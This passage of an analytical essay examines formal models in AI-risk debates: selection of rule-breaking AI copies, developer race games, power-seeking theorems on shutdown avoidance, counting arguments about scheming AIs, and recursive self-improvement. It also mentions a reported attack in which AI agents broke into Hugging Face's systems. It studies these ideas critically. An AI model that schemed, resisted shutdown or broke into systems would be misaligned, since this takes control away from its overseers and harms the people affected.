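| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 88% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 100% | extinct | extinct | 0.47 |

The best share of copies taking the task action is 88% if half of the verdicts are common and 97% if a tenth are. So the claim that selection favours matching the reward frequency fails if any verdicts are separate. The weaker claim that some copies should take the less rewarded action holds if any verdicts are common, but the benefit may come too late to matter. If only 1% of verdicts are common, a population that always takes the task action lasts 500 generations on average and outgrows all the others until then.

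A second change keeps the common verdict and gives the same reversal. Brennan and colleagues let copies that wrongly took the task action keep some of their offspring. If these copies leave 10% as many offspring as successful copies, the best share of copies taking the task action rises from 80% to 89%. At 20% or more, it is best for every copy to take it. Similarly, if copies that wrongly refuse a task keep half their offspring, refusing every time is best whenever the environment rewards the task at most half the time.

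The model also assumes a population so large that exactly a share f takes the task action. Suppose instead that an operator runs ten copies and restores that number after each round. With f at 80%, all ten take the task action 11% of the time, and the population lasts about 47 rounds on average. Growth no longer matters because the operator fixes the number, so the best policy is the one that survives longest. An f of about 54% does this, lasting about 1,300 rounds on average. Matching is therefore not the best policy here, even though all the copies still share one verdict.

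### How developers copy and release models

Brennan and colleagues suggest several places where this kind of selection might occur. A training loop might carry forward the instances that earned a reward, a customer might give the next job to the instance that completed the last one, and a platform might cut off an instance that breaks a rule. They expect common verdicts when a platform applies the same rule to every instance, and separate verdicts when customers each judge their own instance.

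Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the version with separate verdicts. A training batch usually contains many prompts, and the algorithm scores each attempt by itself, so one unusual verdict affects only a small part of the update. The assumption that failure leaves no offspring also doesn't fit released models well. Each copy is a separate run of the same weights, so if a dissatisfied customer ends one run, the developer can still start another.

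A common verdict is more plausible when it applies to a whole version of a model. If a regulator or developer withdraws that version, all its copies go, including those that followed the rules. But variety does not protect a model from this sanction. If each of 100 copies breaks a rule 1% of the time and a single violation ends the deployment, the chance of getting through one round is 37%. Brennan and colleagues treat this case separately and find that, among the policies they compare, only a hard prohibition avoids every violation. In their basic model, though, a prohibition is fatal if the environment sometimes rewards the forbidden action.

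They also trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations, which differed in how valuable the task was and how much the rule mattered. In 60 of them, humans never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. In each group, some networks trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

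After 20,000 generations, only the prediction network with full replay came close to matching the reward frequencies. Its behaviour would put a population's growth rate about 0.001 below the maximum. The reinforcement-trained networks moved towards always taking the more frequently rewarded action. This would put the growth rate at least 1.1 below the maximum, so a population would multiply in each generation by at most a third of the best possible factor.

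The researchers then rewarded only the task. After three or four further exposures to each situation, the prediction network without replay broke the rules more than 97% of the time. The prediction network with full replay broke them 12% of the time after 21 exposures. The reinforcement-trained network with full replay still followed the rules throughout. Retaining old experience therefore preserved what each network had learned, whether or not that matched the reward frequencies.

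These experiments test ways of learning rather than the selection model itself, because the researchers never copied or deleted networks according to their success. Unsurprisingly, a network trained to predict a frequency learns that frequency. The reinforcement result is more useful for language models, because reinforcement resembles how developers train them and did not produce matching.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their agents cannot ask for clarification or manipulate the people who judge them, and the model shows only what an environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value. They open the paper with the July 2026 attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but say that such incidents do not show the paper's selection mechanism at work. They leave open whether real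 language models match reward frequencies, and propose an experiment to test this.

### A race between developers

The second dispute is over whether developers competing to build a powerful AI system would be safer if they knew more about one another. Secrecy can lead a team to overestimate its rivals and cut corners needlessly. Albert Einstein said after World War II that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But openness can show two teams that they are nearly level, which gives each a reason to hurry.

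Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the question as a game.

- *Players.* There are n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- *Choices.* Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- *Payoffs.* The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is their *enmity*. If the project fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.
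- *Equilibrium.* The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When µ is small, a team can gain more by skimping on safety than by being good at its work. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the lead between them determines how safe the winner is. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the other team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without tempting its rival to overtake. If the teams are tied, the winner takes no safety precautions. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means 30% safety and a 70% chance of disaster.

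If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium for two teams is s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the most risk, because they expect to be behind.

In the third case, the teams do not even know their own capabilities. Both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by d in the half of cases where the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e).

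The table shows the resulting chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and in the first and third rows each step towards more information raises the danger. This is because a risky winner requires both teams to be weak under private information, but only to be close under public information. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ. Public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues also report this exception.

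Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With e = 1 and µ = 2, five teams with no information face a 60% chance of disaster, while two teams face none. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

### When the better team can lose

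Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. It looks like a harmless simplification, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the team that is behind a chance. In their version, two states compete and the probability that one of them wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

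The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 73% if m is 10 and 98% if m is 40. As m goes to infinity, the game becomes the one from 2013.

The effect is clearest for two equally capable states that both know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by md/4, which is worth e × s each time it turns a loss into a win. The cut costs it d in the half of cases where it wins. Setting the two equal gives

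s = 2/(me)

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, safety is 56% when m is 4 and 22% when m is 10. The dead heat, which made public information so dangerous in the original game, therefore becomes much safer once luck plays a large part.

For a race with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. Public information makes states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and m determines which effect is larger.

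With these settings, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race put the chance of disaster at about 49% under both kinds of information. Because the gap almost disappears, the claim that "openness is dangerous in decisive races" overstates the effect here. The gap is larger at other settings, such as those in the first row of the table.

Another part of the 2013 result still holds after this change. States that know nothing, not even their own capability, are never in more danger than states with private information. But this finding has little practical use because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, real states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology, and nobody could make them forget it.

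Applying the result requires an estimate of m, which is hard to get. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the participants sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was working in secret and spending far more. These changes are consistent with a rise in decisiveness, but the war had also become more intense, which would have raised enmity.

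They also compare four historical cases. The United States began a dangerous build-up of missiles in the 1950s when it wrongly believed it was far behind, and South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The public launch of Sputnik set off a close race in space, while countries that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons have mostly stayed out of the race. Each case matches the model's prediction for one combination of information and gap, but one example per combination illustrates the model more than it tests it.

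### What the race models share

The two race models do not independently support the results they share, because one generalises the other. In both, teams choose once and cannot drop out, make agreements, or decide what to reveal. More safety always lowers a team's score. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest future work on several of these points, including spying, voluntary disclosure, agreements, and a level of decisiveness that changes during the race.

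*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to manage its risks. It finds that a lagging state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who describe the model as one in which the race unfolds over time, a larger gap between the rivals *raises* the risk when enmity is high. In the two games above, a larger known gap lowers the risk, except in a perfectly decisive race, where it has no effect. So the benefit of openness for rivals who are far apart may depend on the assumption that everyone chooses only once.

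### Finding the change that matters

A reader can test a formal model by asking which single change of assumption would reverse its conclusion, and whether its authors tried that change. Brennan and colleagues did, and put the results in an appendix. Armstrong and colleagues listed possible refinements in a footnote, including uncertain information and uncertain outcomes, but judged the simple model enough to give useful insights. Another team later found that adding luck could reverse the ranking of public and private information.

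The best simplifications to test are assumptions that set something to an extreme, such as always, never, everyone or no one. Two examples are "the highest score always wins" and "failures leave no offspring." If a paper doesn't report what happens when such an assumption is relaxed, a reader can often work out a small case by hand.

For example, both race models assume that a disaster hurts everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues varied how much states mind a disaster, but a disaster in their model still affects both the winner and the loser. Suppose instead that a disaster harms only the team that causes it and leaves the other team as well off as if the winner had succeeded. Losing is then always worth 1 − e.

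In the two-team game with public information, the rival compares s − Δ with 1 − e, so the leader's safety becomes 1 − e + Δ instead of Δ/e. With private information, the same reasoning as before gives 1 − e + x/2 instead of x/(1 + e). Both values are capped at 1. The table compares the chance of disaster when e = 0.5 and µ = 1, settings at which public information was safer than private information.

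| Who suffers from a disaster | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 56% | 42% |
| Only the team that causes it | 17% | 21% |

The order reverses, and with this payoff public information is never safer than private information at any level of enmity, as long as the highest score always wins. The exception that Armstrong and colleagues found at low enmity therefore depends on the disaster being shared. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe, but not for an accident that mainly damages the developer responsible, such as a failed product.

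## Comparing the theorem with the claim: power-seeking and counting arguments

A theorem can survive every test of its simplifications and still leave a dispute open because it addresses something other than the disputed claim. One such dispute is whether capable AI systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The reasoning is that some means, such as staying in operation, help with so many goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Critics reply that such stories project human drives onto machines.

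### Three final states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they revised up to 2021. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that reward is not the optimisation target.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a final state, A. The other leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to either of two other final states, B or C. Only the final states carry rewards, and each reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The three states are then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is best with probability 2/3. If the junction led to nine final states instead of two, that probability would be 9/10.

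Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from there if it acted perfectly, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A offers 1/2 on average, and the junction offers 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Here the action that leads to more power is also best more often, but that is not always true. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is best only one time in three because it is a detour for most reward functions.

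The choice of distribution matters less than it seems. Any three different rewards, say 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and A gets the 5 in only two of them. The proof of the general theorem pairs each assignment in which A is best with the one made by swapping the rewards of A and B. The second action is best in the swapped assignment, so the first action can never be best in a majority of assignments.

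The theorem applies to a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite list of states in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A long-run option is a pattern the agent can settle into, described by how often it visits each state. Suppose that one set of long-run options meets the symmetry condition of containing a copy of another, which means that swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Suppose also that no other option worth choosing shares a state with either set. Then, if the rewards of any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of these assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

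Shutdown is the most important application of the theorem. A system that has shut down stays in one state permanently, while a running system can usually settle into many others. According to a corollary, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its score. Dying immediately leads only to the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

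### From the theorem to a trained system

Predicting how real AI systems will behave from this result requires several more premises. The most obvious is that all the reassignments of rewards are about equally likely. Developers don't choose rewards that way. If they want outcome A and succeed in giving it the highest reward 90% of the time, the second action is best only 10% of the time. The theorem remains true because it counts assignments without weighting them by probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that developers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

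Real reward functions also usually depend on features that states share, such as speed or profit, and seldom give every state its own separate number. Suppose the reward is a state's position on a line multiplied by a number w, which is as likely to be negative as positive. With B at 0, C at 1 and A at 2, A is best when w is positive and B is best when w is negative, so the second action is best half the time. If A lies between B and C, the second action is always best. Both results differ from the earlier two in three, although the actions and states are the same.

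The theorem also requires a symmetrical environment, and small irregularities can break the symmetry. Suppose an agent heading for B or C ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Relabelling the outcomes cannot turn a certain arrival at A into an uncertain arrival at B or C, so the theorem no longer applies. Its conclusion still holds in this case, because the second action is best 63% of the time when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

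The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally and sees the complete state of its environment, which is rarely true of trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. An agent that finds the best final state 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random still takes the second action two times in three. But an agent with a fixed habit of taking the first action takes it whatever the rewards are. Relaxing optimality therefore extends the result to a trained system only if the system's choices follow its goal closely enough.

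The agent must also have the right kind of goal. Reinforcement learning may produce a collection of habits, or a system that pursues something other than its training reward. One could apply the theorem to the goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning, but then one would have to count over those goals, and nobody knows how they are distributed. The agent must be patient too. If it values only the reward at the next step, having more choices later gives it no reason to prefer either action.

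Finally, the theorem supports the claim only if "power" means the kind of power people fear. In the theorem it means being able to achieve many possible goals. A robot that avoids knocking over a vase keeps more goals achievable, but that doesn't make it a threat. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take power away from others.

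### Objections and a reply about training

Bostrom's definition combines two claims: that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The first can be true without the second. Winning a lottery would help with most human goals, but few people organise their lives around it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. His earlier paper on the mathematical versions, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

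In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that critics most dislike, that an agent's desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices this makes more likely. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's present desires. These biases don't show that the agent would seek every kind of power on Bostrom's list. Because the result concerns an agent whose desires nobody has tried to shape, it also doesn't establish how large the biases would be in a system that developers had trained.

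*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may have limited predictive value. In many situations, no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. One choice might bring more money and another more allies, and neither set of opportunities contains a copy of the other. The paper argues that the thesis should predict more when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option outranks the rest. The theorem may therefore be more informative about systems that could take over than about ordinary assistants, which makes its predictions hard to check in advance.

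Turner became much more sceptical. He has since joked that he wrote two papers of irrelevant counting arguments, and he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to repair the link to training. They consider a trained agent that meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Many possible goals fit its training rewards, because those rewards leave open how much it values states it never reached. Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state where the agent could remain creates a new goal that favours carrying on. If neither state appeared in training, the new goal fits the training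 rewards just as well.

Swapping the two rewards turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, but it doesn't always do the reverse, because the agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly and the shutdown reward only once. Suppose that each step's reward counts 95% as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 per step is worth 20 in total. A goal that assigns 30 to shutdown and 1 per step to carrying on favours shutdown. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on, at 30 per step, is worth 600. A goal that assigns 10 to shutdown and 1 per step to carrying on favours carrying on both before and after the swap.

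If both rewards are drawn at random from between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only 2.5% of the time. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so with a single alternative, shutdown would be best 50% of the time. How a modeller represents shutdown can therefore matter as much as anything about the agent's goals.

This reply answers the complaint that the original theorem ignored training, because it counts only goals that fit the training rewards. But to conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, we still have to assume that, among those goals, training doesn't strongly favor the ones that accept shutdown. The result also suggests testing what happens when developers include shutdown in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown would then usually change the training rewards, so the argument would no longer hold in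 the same way.

### Results that change colour

Paul Pfleiderer, a professor of finance at Stanford, described a general version of this problem in *Chameleons* (2014), a paper about the misuse of theoretical models in finance and economics. A model becomes a chameleon when its assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions there. If someone challenges the assumptions, defenders say the model is only a thought experiment. Once the challenge has passed, they go back to drawing practical conclusions from it.

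Pfleiderer accepted that an unrealistic model can stay on the bookshelf, in his phrase, as an exploration of what follows from some assumptions. But he thought those assumptions should be checked against what we already know about the world before anyone uses the model to guide a decision. He also warned that a modeller can produce almost any result by choosing suitable assumptions, so deriving a conclusion from a model is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. One of his examples, a model in which banks do best with very high levels of debt, leaves out many of the usual reasons for thinking such debt dangerous.

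The power-seeking theorem can also be read as a claim about the world when it is a result about a model. Turner and colleagues write in their discussion that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible, but in their conclusion they write that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Both statements are defensible, since the first is about agents in the model and the second is about the world. A reader who remembers only the paper's title can easily apply the words "optimal", "tend" and "power" to chatbots, where each word has a different meaning or none.

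### Counting goals

A related argument concerns *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training as a way to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a probability of about 25% that an AI would scheme if developers trained it with standard methods on varied, long tasks, and if it was somewhat better than human, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation.

Carlsmith's basic reason comes from counting the possible goals that would lead an AI to get high reward. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a much more specific goal to earn the same reward. In the strict version of the argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that get high reward, so we should expect training to select a schemer, other things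 being equal. Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version. Its premise is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, and its conclusion is that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training would avoid it.

Carlsmith also explains why the count could be misleading. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. He guesses that this loss outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals. Scheming might also be a poor way to gain power, for instance if training keeps changing the AI's goals however well it performs.

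Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a network trained to add them could answer each pair with any of 19,999 sums. In the experiment they describe, researchers trained a network on 992 of these pairs. The number of ways to answer all the pairs while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways give wrong answers to nearly every other pair. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add.

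The parody defeats any argument that moves directly from "most of the possibilities are X" to "training will probably produce X". It does not show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. To support that estimate, they need evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they offer some. They argue, for example, that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a real chance to escape. Carlsmith has replied that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it is unclear that a tendency towards consistency would rule it out.

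### A half or a tenth

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. This rule is a problem because the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes.

Suppose 30 goals would each lead an AI to perform well in training, and 27 of them would make it a schemer. The other three correspond to the three kinds of non-schemer in Carlsmith's classification, one for each. The first kind wants reward for its own sake, the second wants what training was meant to reward, and the third has picked up some other goal that happens to earn reward, without seeking reward as a strategy. The table shows what indifference implies for these 30 goals.

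| What gets equal probability | Chance of a schemer | Chance of a non-schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 30 goals | 90% | 10% |
| "Schemer" and "non-schemer" | 50% | 50% |
| Each of the four kinds of system | 25% | 75% |

The AI is the same in every row. Adding more scheming goals to the list would raise the figure in the first row and leave the other two unchanged. The 25% in the last row matches Carlsmith's own estimate only by coincidence, since he reached his by weighing many considerations.

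Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an analogy. Suppose you know that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. The probability is 91% if you count restaurants and 33% if you count cuisines. If you then learn that Bob went golfing last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, that suggests he likes golf but tells you little about what he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith argued, the fact that networks don't memorise their training data tells us about one property that training favours, and may tell us little about schemers.

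The analogy shows why counting can be a reasonable starting point when we know very little. It also shows that this starting point is weak, since nobody would keep betting on Chinese food after learning that Bob dislikes it. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than the debate about indifference.

### Counting settings instead of behaviours

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of a network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings can produce the same behaviour.

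A toy network with ten on/off switches shows how much the choice of what to count matters. The network has to answer nine yes-or-no questions that were not in its training data. If the first switch is off, the network applies the general rule it learned, which answers every question correctly, and the other nine switches have no effect. If the first switch is on, each of the others sets the answer to one question. Only one of the 512 possible sets of answers is entirely correct, so counting behaviours gives the network a 0.2% chance of getting everything right. But 513 of the 1,024 switch settings produce that set, so counting settings gives a chance of just over 50%.

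The general rule does well because it leaves nine switches free. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay makes the same point about goals, arguing that counting and simplicity are equivalent because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. On this view, counting properly predicts that networks generalise, so the parody fails.

The count favours schemers only if scheming puts fewer constraints on an AI's motives than doing what the developers intend. Suppose that nine switches describe those motives. Scheming requires m of them to be in particular positions, to provide the extra reasoning, and the rest can name any goal. Doing what the developers intend requires k switches to be in particular positions, to specify what that is. Then 2 to the power (9 − m) settings produce a schemer and 2 to the power (9 − k) produce a non-schemer, so the ratio of schemers to non-schemers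 is 2 to the power (k − m). If m is 0 and k is 9, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 512 to 1. If m is 6 and k is 3, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 8 to 1. Nobody has measured anything like k or m in a large language model. Hubinger has said that researchers do not understand the space of network weights well enough to run such arguments effectively, and Turner has made much the same point.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal state what a count of this kind would have to establish. Their hypothesis that aligned systems drift depends on such a count. They divide the space of a network's weights into regions of alignment and regions of covert misalignment, where a dangerous system performs about as well in training as an aligned one. They then make three claims.

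1. The regions of covert misalignment have a dramatically larger total area than the regions of alignment.
2. Paths along which training performance stays good connect all these regions. Otherwise, training would keep a system from crossing between them.
3. Other things being equal, after many training steps a system is more likely to end up in a region with a larger area, wherever it started.

As far as they know, nobody has tested these claims. They also say most of the misalignment they have seen so far looks like characters from the pre-training text or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than goals that models acquired by chance.

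### What training prefers

Even measuring "area" requires a choice of variables. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes. If all we know is that their sides are at most 2 centimetres long, we might spread our probability evenly over the lengths and conclude that half the cubes have sides under 1 centimetre. We could equally well spread it evenly over the volumes, which run up to 8 cubic centimetres, and conclude that only one eighth do. Areas in the space of weights have the same problem, because rescaling the weights changes the areas without changing what any network does.

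The usual solution is to use the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. This distribution is part of the training process, so it gives the areas a physical meaning that a principle of indifference alone can't. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this approach in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting weights in small steps. For a range of small networks, they compared how often training arrived at a given function to the estimated chance that random weights would compute that function, given that they fit the training data. The two were strongly correlated, and both favoured simple functions with few errors on new data.

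This is some evidence for a version of the third claim, at least in networks of that size. It also means that a large region of weights tends to go with simplicity and good generalisation, which counts against using the number of *functions* to show that schemers are common. It doesn't establish whether an honest system or a schemer would occupy the larger region, because both can fit the training data and may generalise well to similar tasks.

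Theory also gives cases where the starting point matters and area does not. Suppose a model has two weights, and its only training example requires them to add up to 2, which infinitely many pairs do. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the steps stop once the sum is right. A model that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both fit the training example perfectly, but on a new example that uses only the first weight, one answers 1 and the other answers 2.5. Counting the solutions would not have predicted either result.

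In this example, the third claim is false because where the model ends up depends entirely on where it started. A large network trained with noise may behave differently, because the noise can push the weights along the line of solutions. Someone would have to measure, among other things, whether that happens and how quickly.

Belrose and Pope describe another experiment, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. The weights of these networks often lie close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, the ordinary network was right on 98.5% of new examples, while all the bad ones nearby were right on less than 53%, barely better than chance. Ordinary training might miss the bad solutions because the good ones occupy more area, or because it doesn't find solutions in proportion to their area. The experiment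 fits both explanations, so it can't settle the third claim, but it does show that bad solutions are available.

### Questions for the person who cites the theorem

To check whether a theorem is about the same things as the disputed claim, one can write its conclusion next to the claim and look for replaced words. "Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown" easily becomes "most AI systems will avoid shutdown". This replaces reward functions with systems and optimal policies with trained behaviour, and each replacement requires separate evidence. The same check applies to the parody of the counting argument, because the parody is about whether a network answers new problems correctly, and a schemer could answer all of them correctly.

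Anyone who attaches a probability to a count should say where the probability comes from. Each face of a die has a one in six chance because someone made the die symmetrical. Random starting weights come from a distribution that developers choose and can write down. If no such process produces the probability, it expresses a person's uncertainty, and readers should ask how it changes when the possibilities are divided in another reasonable way. If it changes from 90% to 25%, as in the table above, the count provides very little evidence.

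The burden of justification is harder to assign. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". In the case of scheming, that last clause requires someone who puts the probability at one in a thousand to explain why training would favour the rarer outcome, a model that doesn't scheme. But someone who uses the argument to call scheming likely has already assumed a measure over the space by speaking of "drawing" from it, and has to justify that measure.

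The burden of proof can be different when deciding whether to release a system than when debating what to believe. An engineer can ask for a load test without first showing that a bridge will probably fall. Similarly, a developer that responds to worries about scheming by pointing out that counting arguments are weak has removed one reason for concern, but still has no evidence about the motives of the system it wants to release.

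## Measuring the deciding quantity: AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas for the next generation of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that this could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research and that research can produce more capable AI. Some people expect the loop to keep accelerating progress without further help. Others expect a temporary boost, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need scarce computing power. Both sides largely accept the same formal model but disagree about the values of its parameters.

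People often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they use the term inconsistently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI makes progress speed up even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Full automation does not guarantee this, because in the paper's model, machines that can design better machines may still take longer and longer to find each improvement. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

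### How long each doubling takes

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability halves. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026, so by that measure S rose by the same factor.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Apart from a constant, it gives

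growth rate of S = (research effort)^λ / S^β

The exponent λ is the return to added research effort. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is above zero and research effort stays the same, progress slows.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to S and

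growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, this factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, the third takes 0.76, and the whole infinite series takes about 7.7 years. S then becomes infinite in the equation, which is the strict meaning of an intelligence explosion. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so S keeps growing but its growth rate keeps falling.

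The deciding quantity is therefore λ − β, which must be above zero for acceleration. As with the retraining loop, the outcome depends on whether a single factor is above or below 1.

Real software can improve only up to some limit. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes the distance to that limit and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. The forum version discusses a million-fold improvement, or about 20 doublings, and quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

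| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 7.2 times the first |
| 0 | the same | 20 times the first |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 101 times the first |

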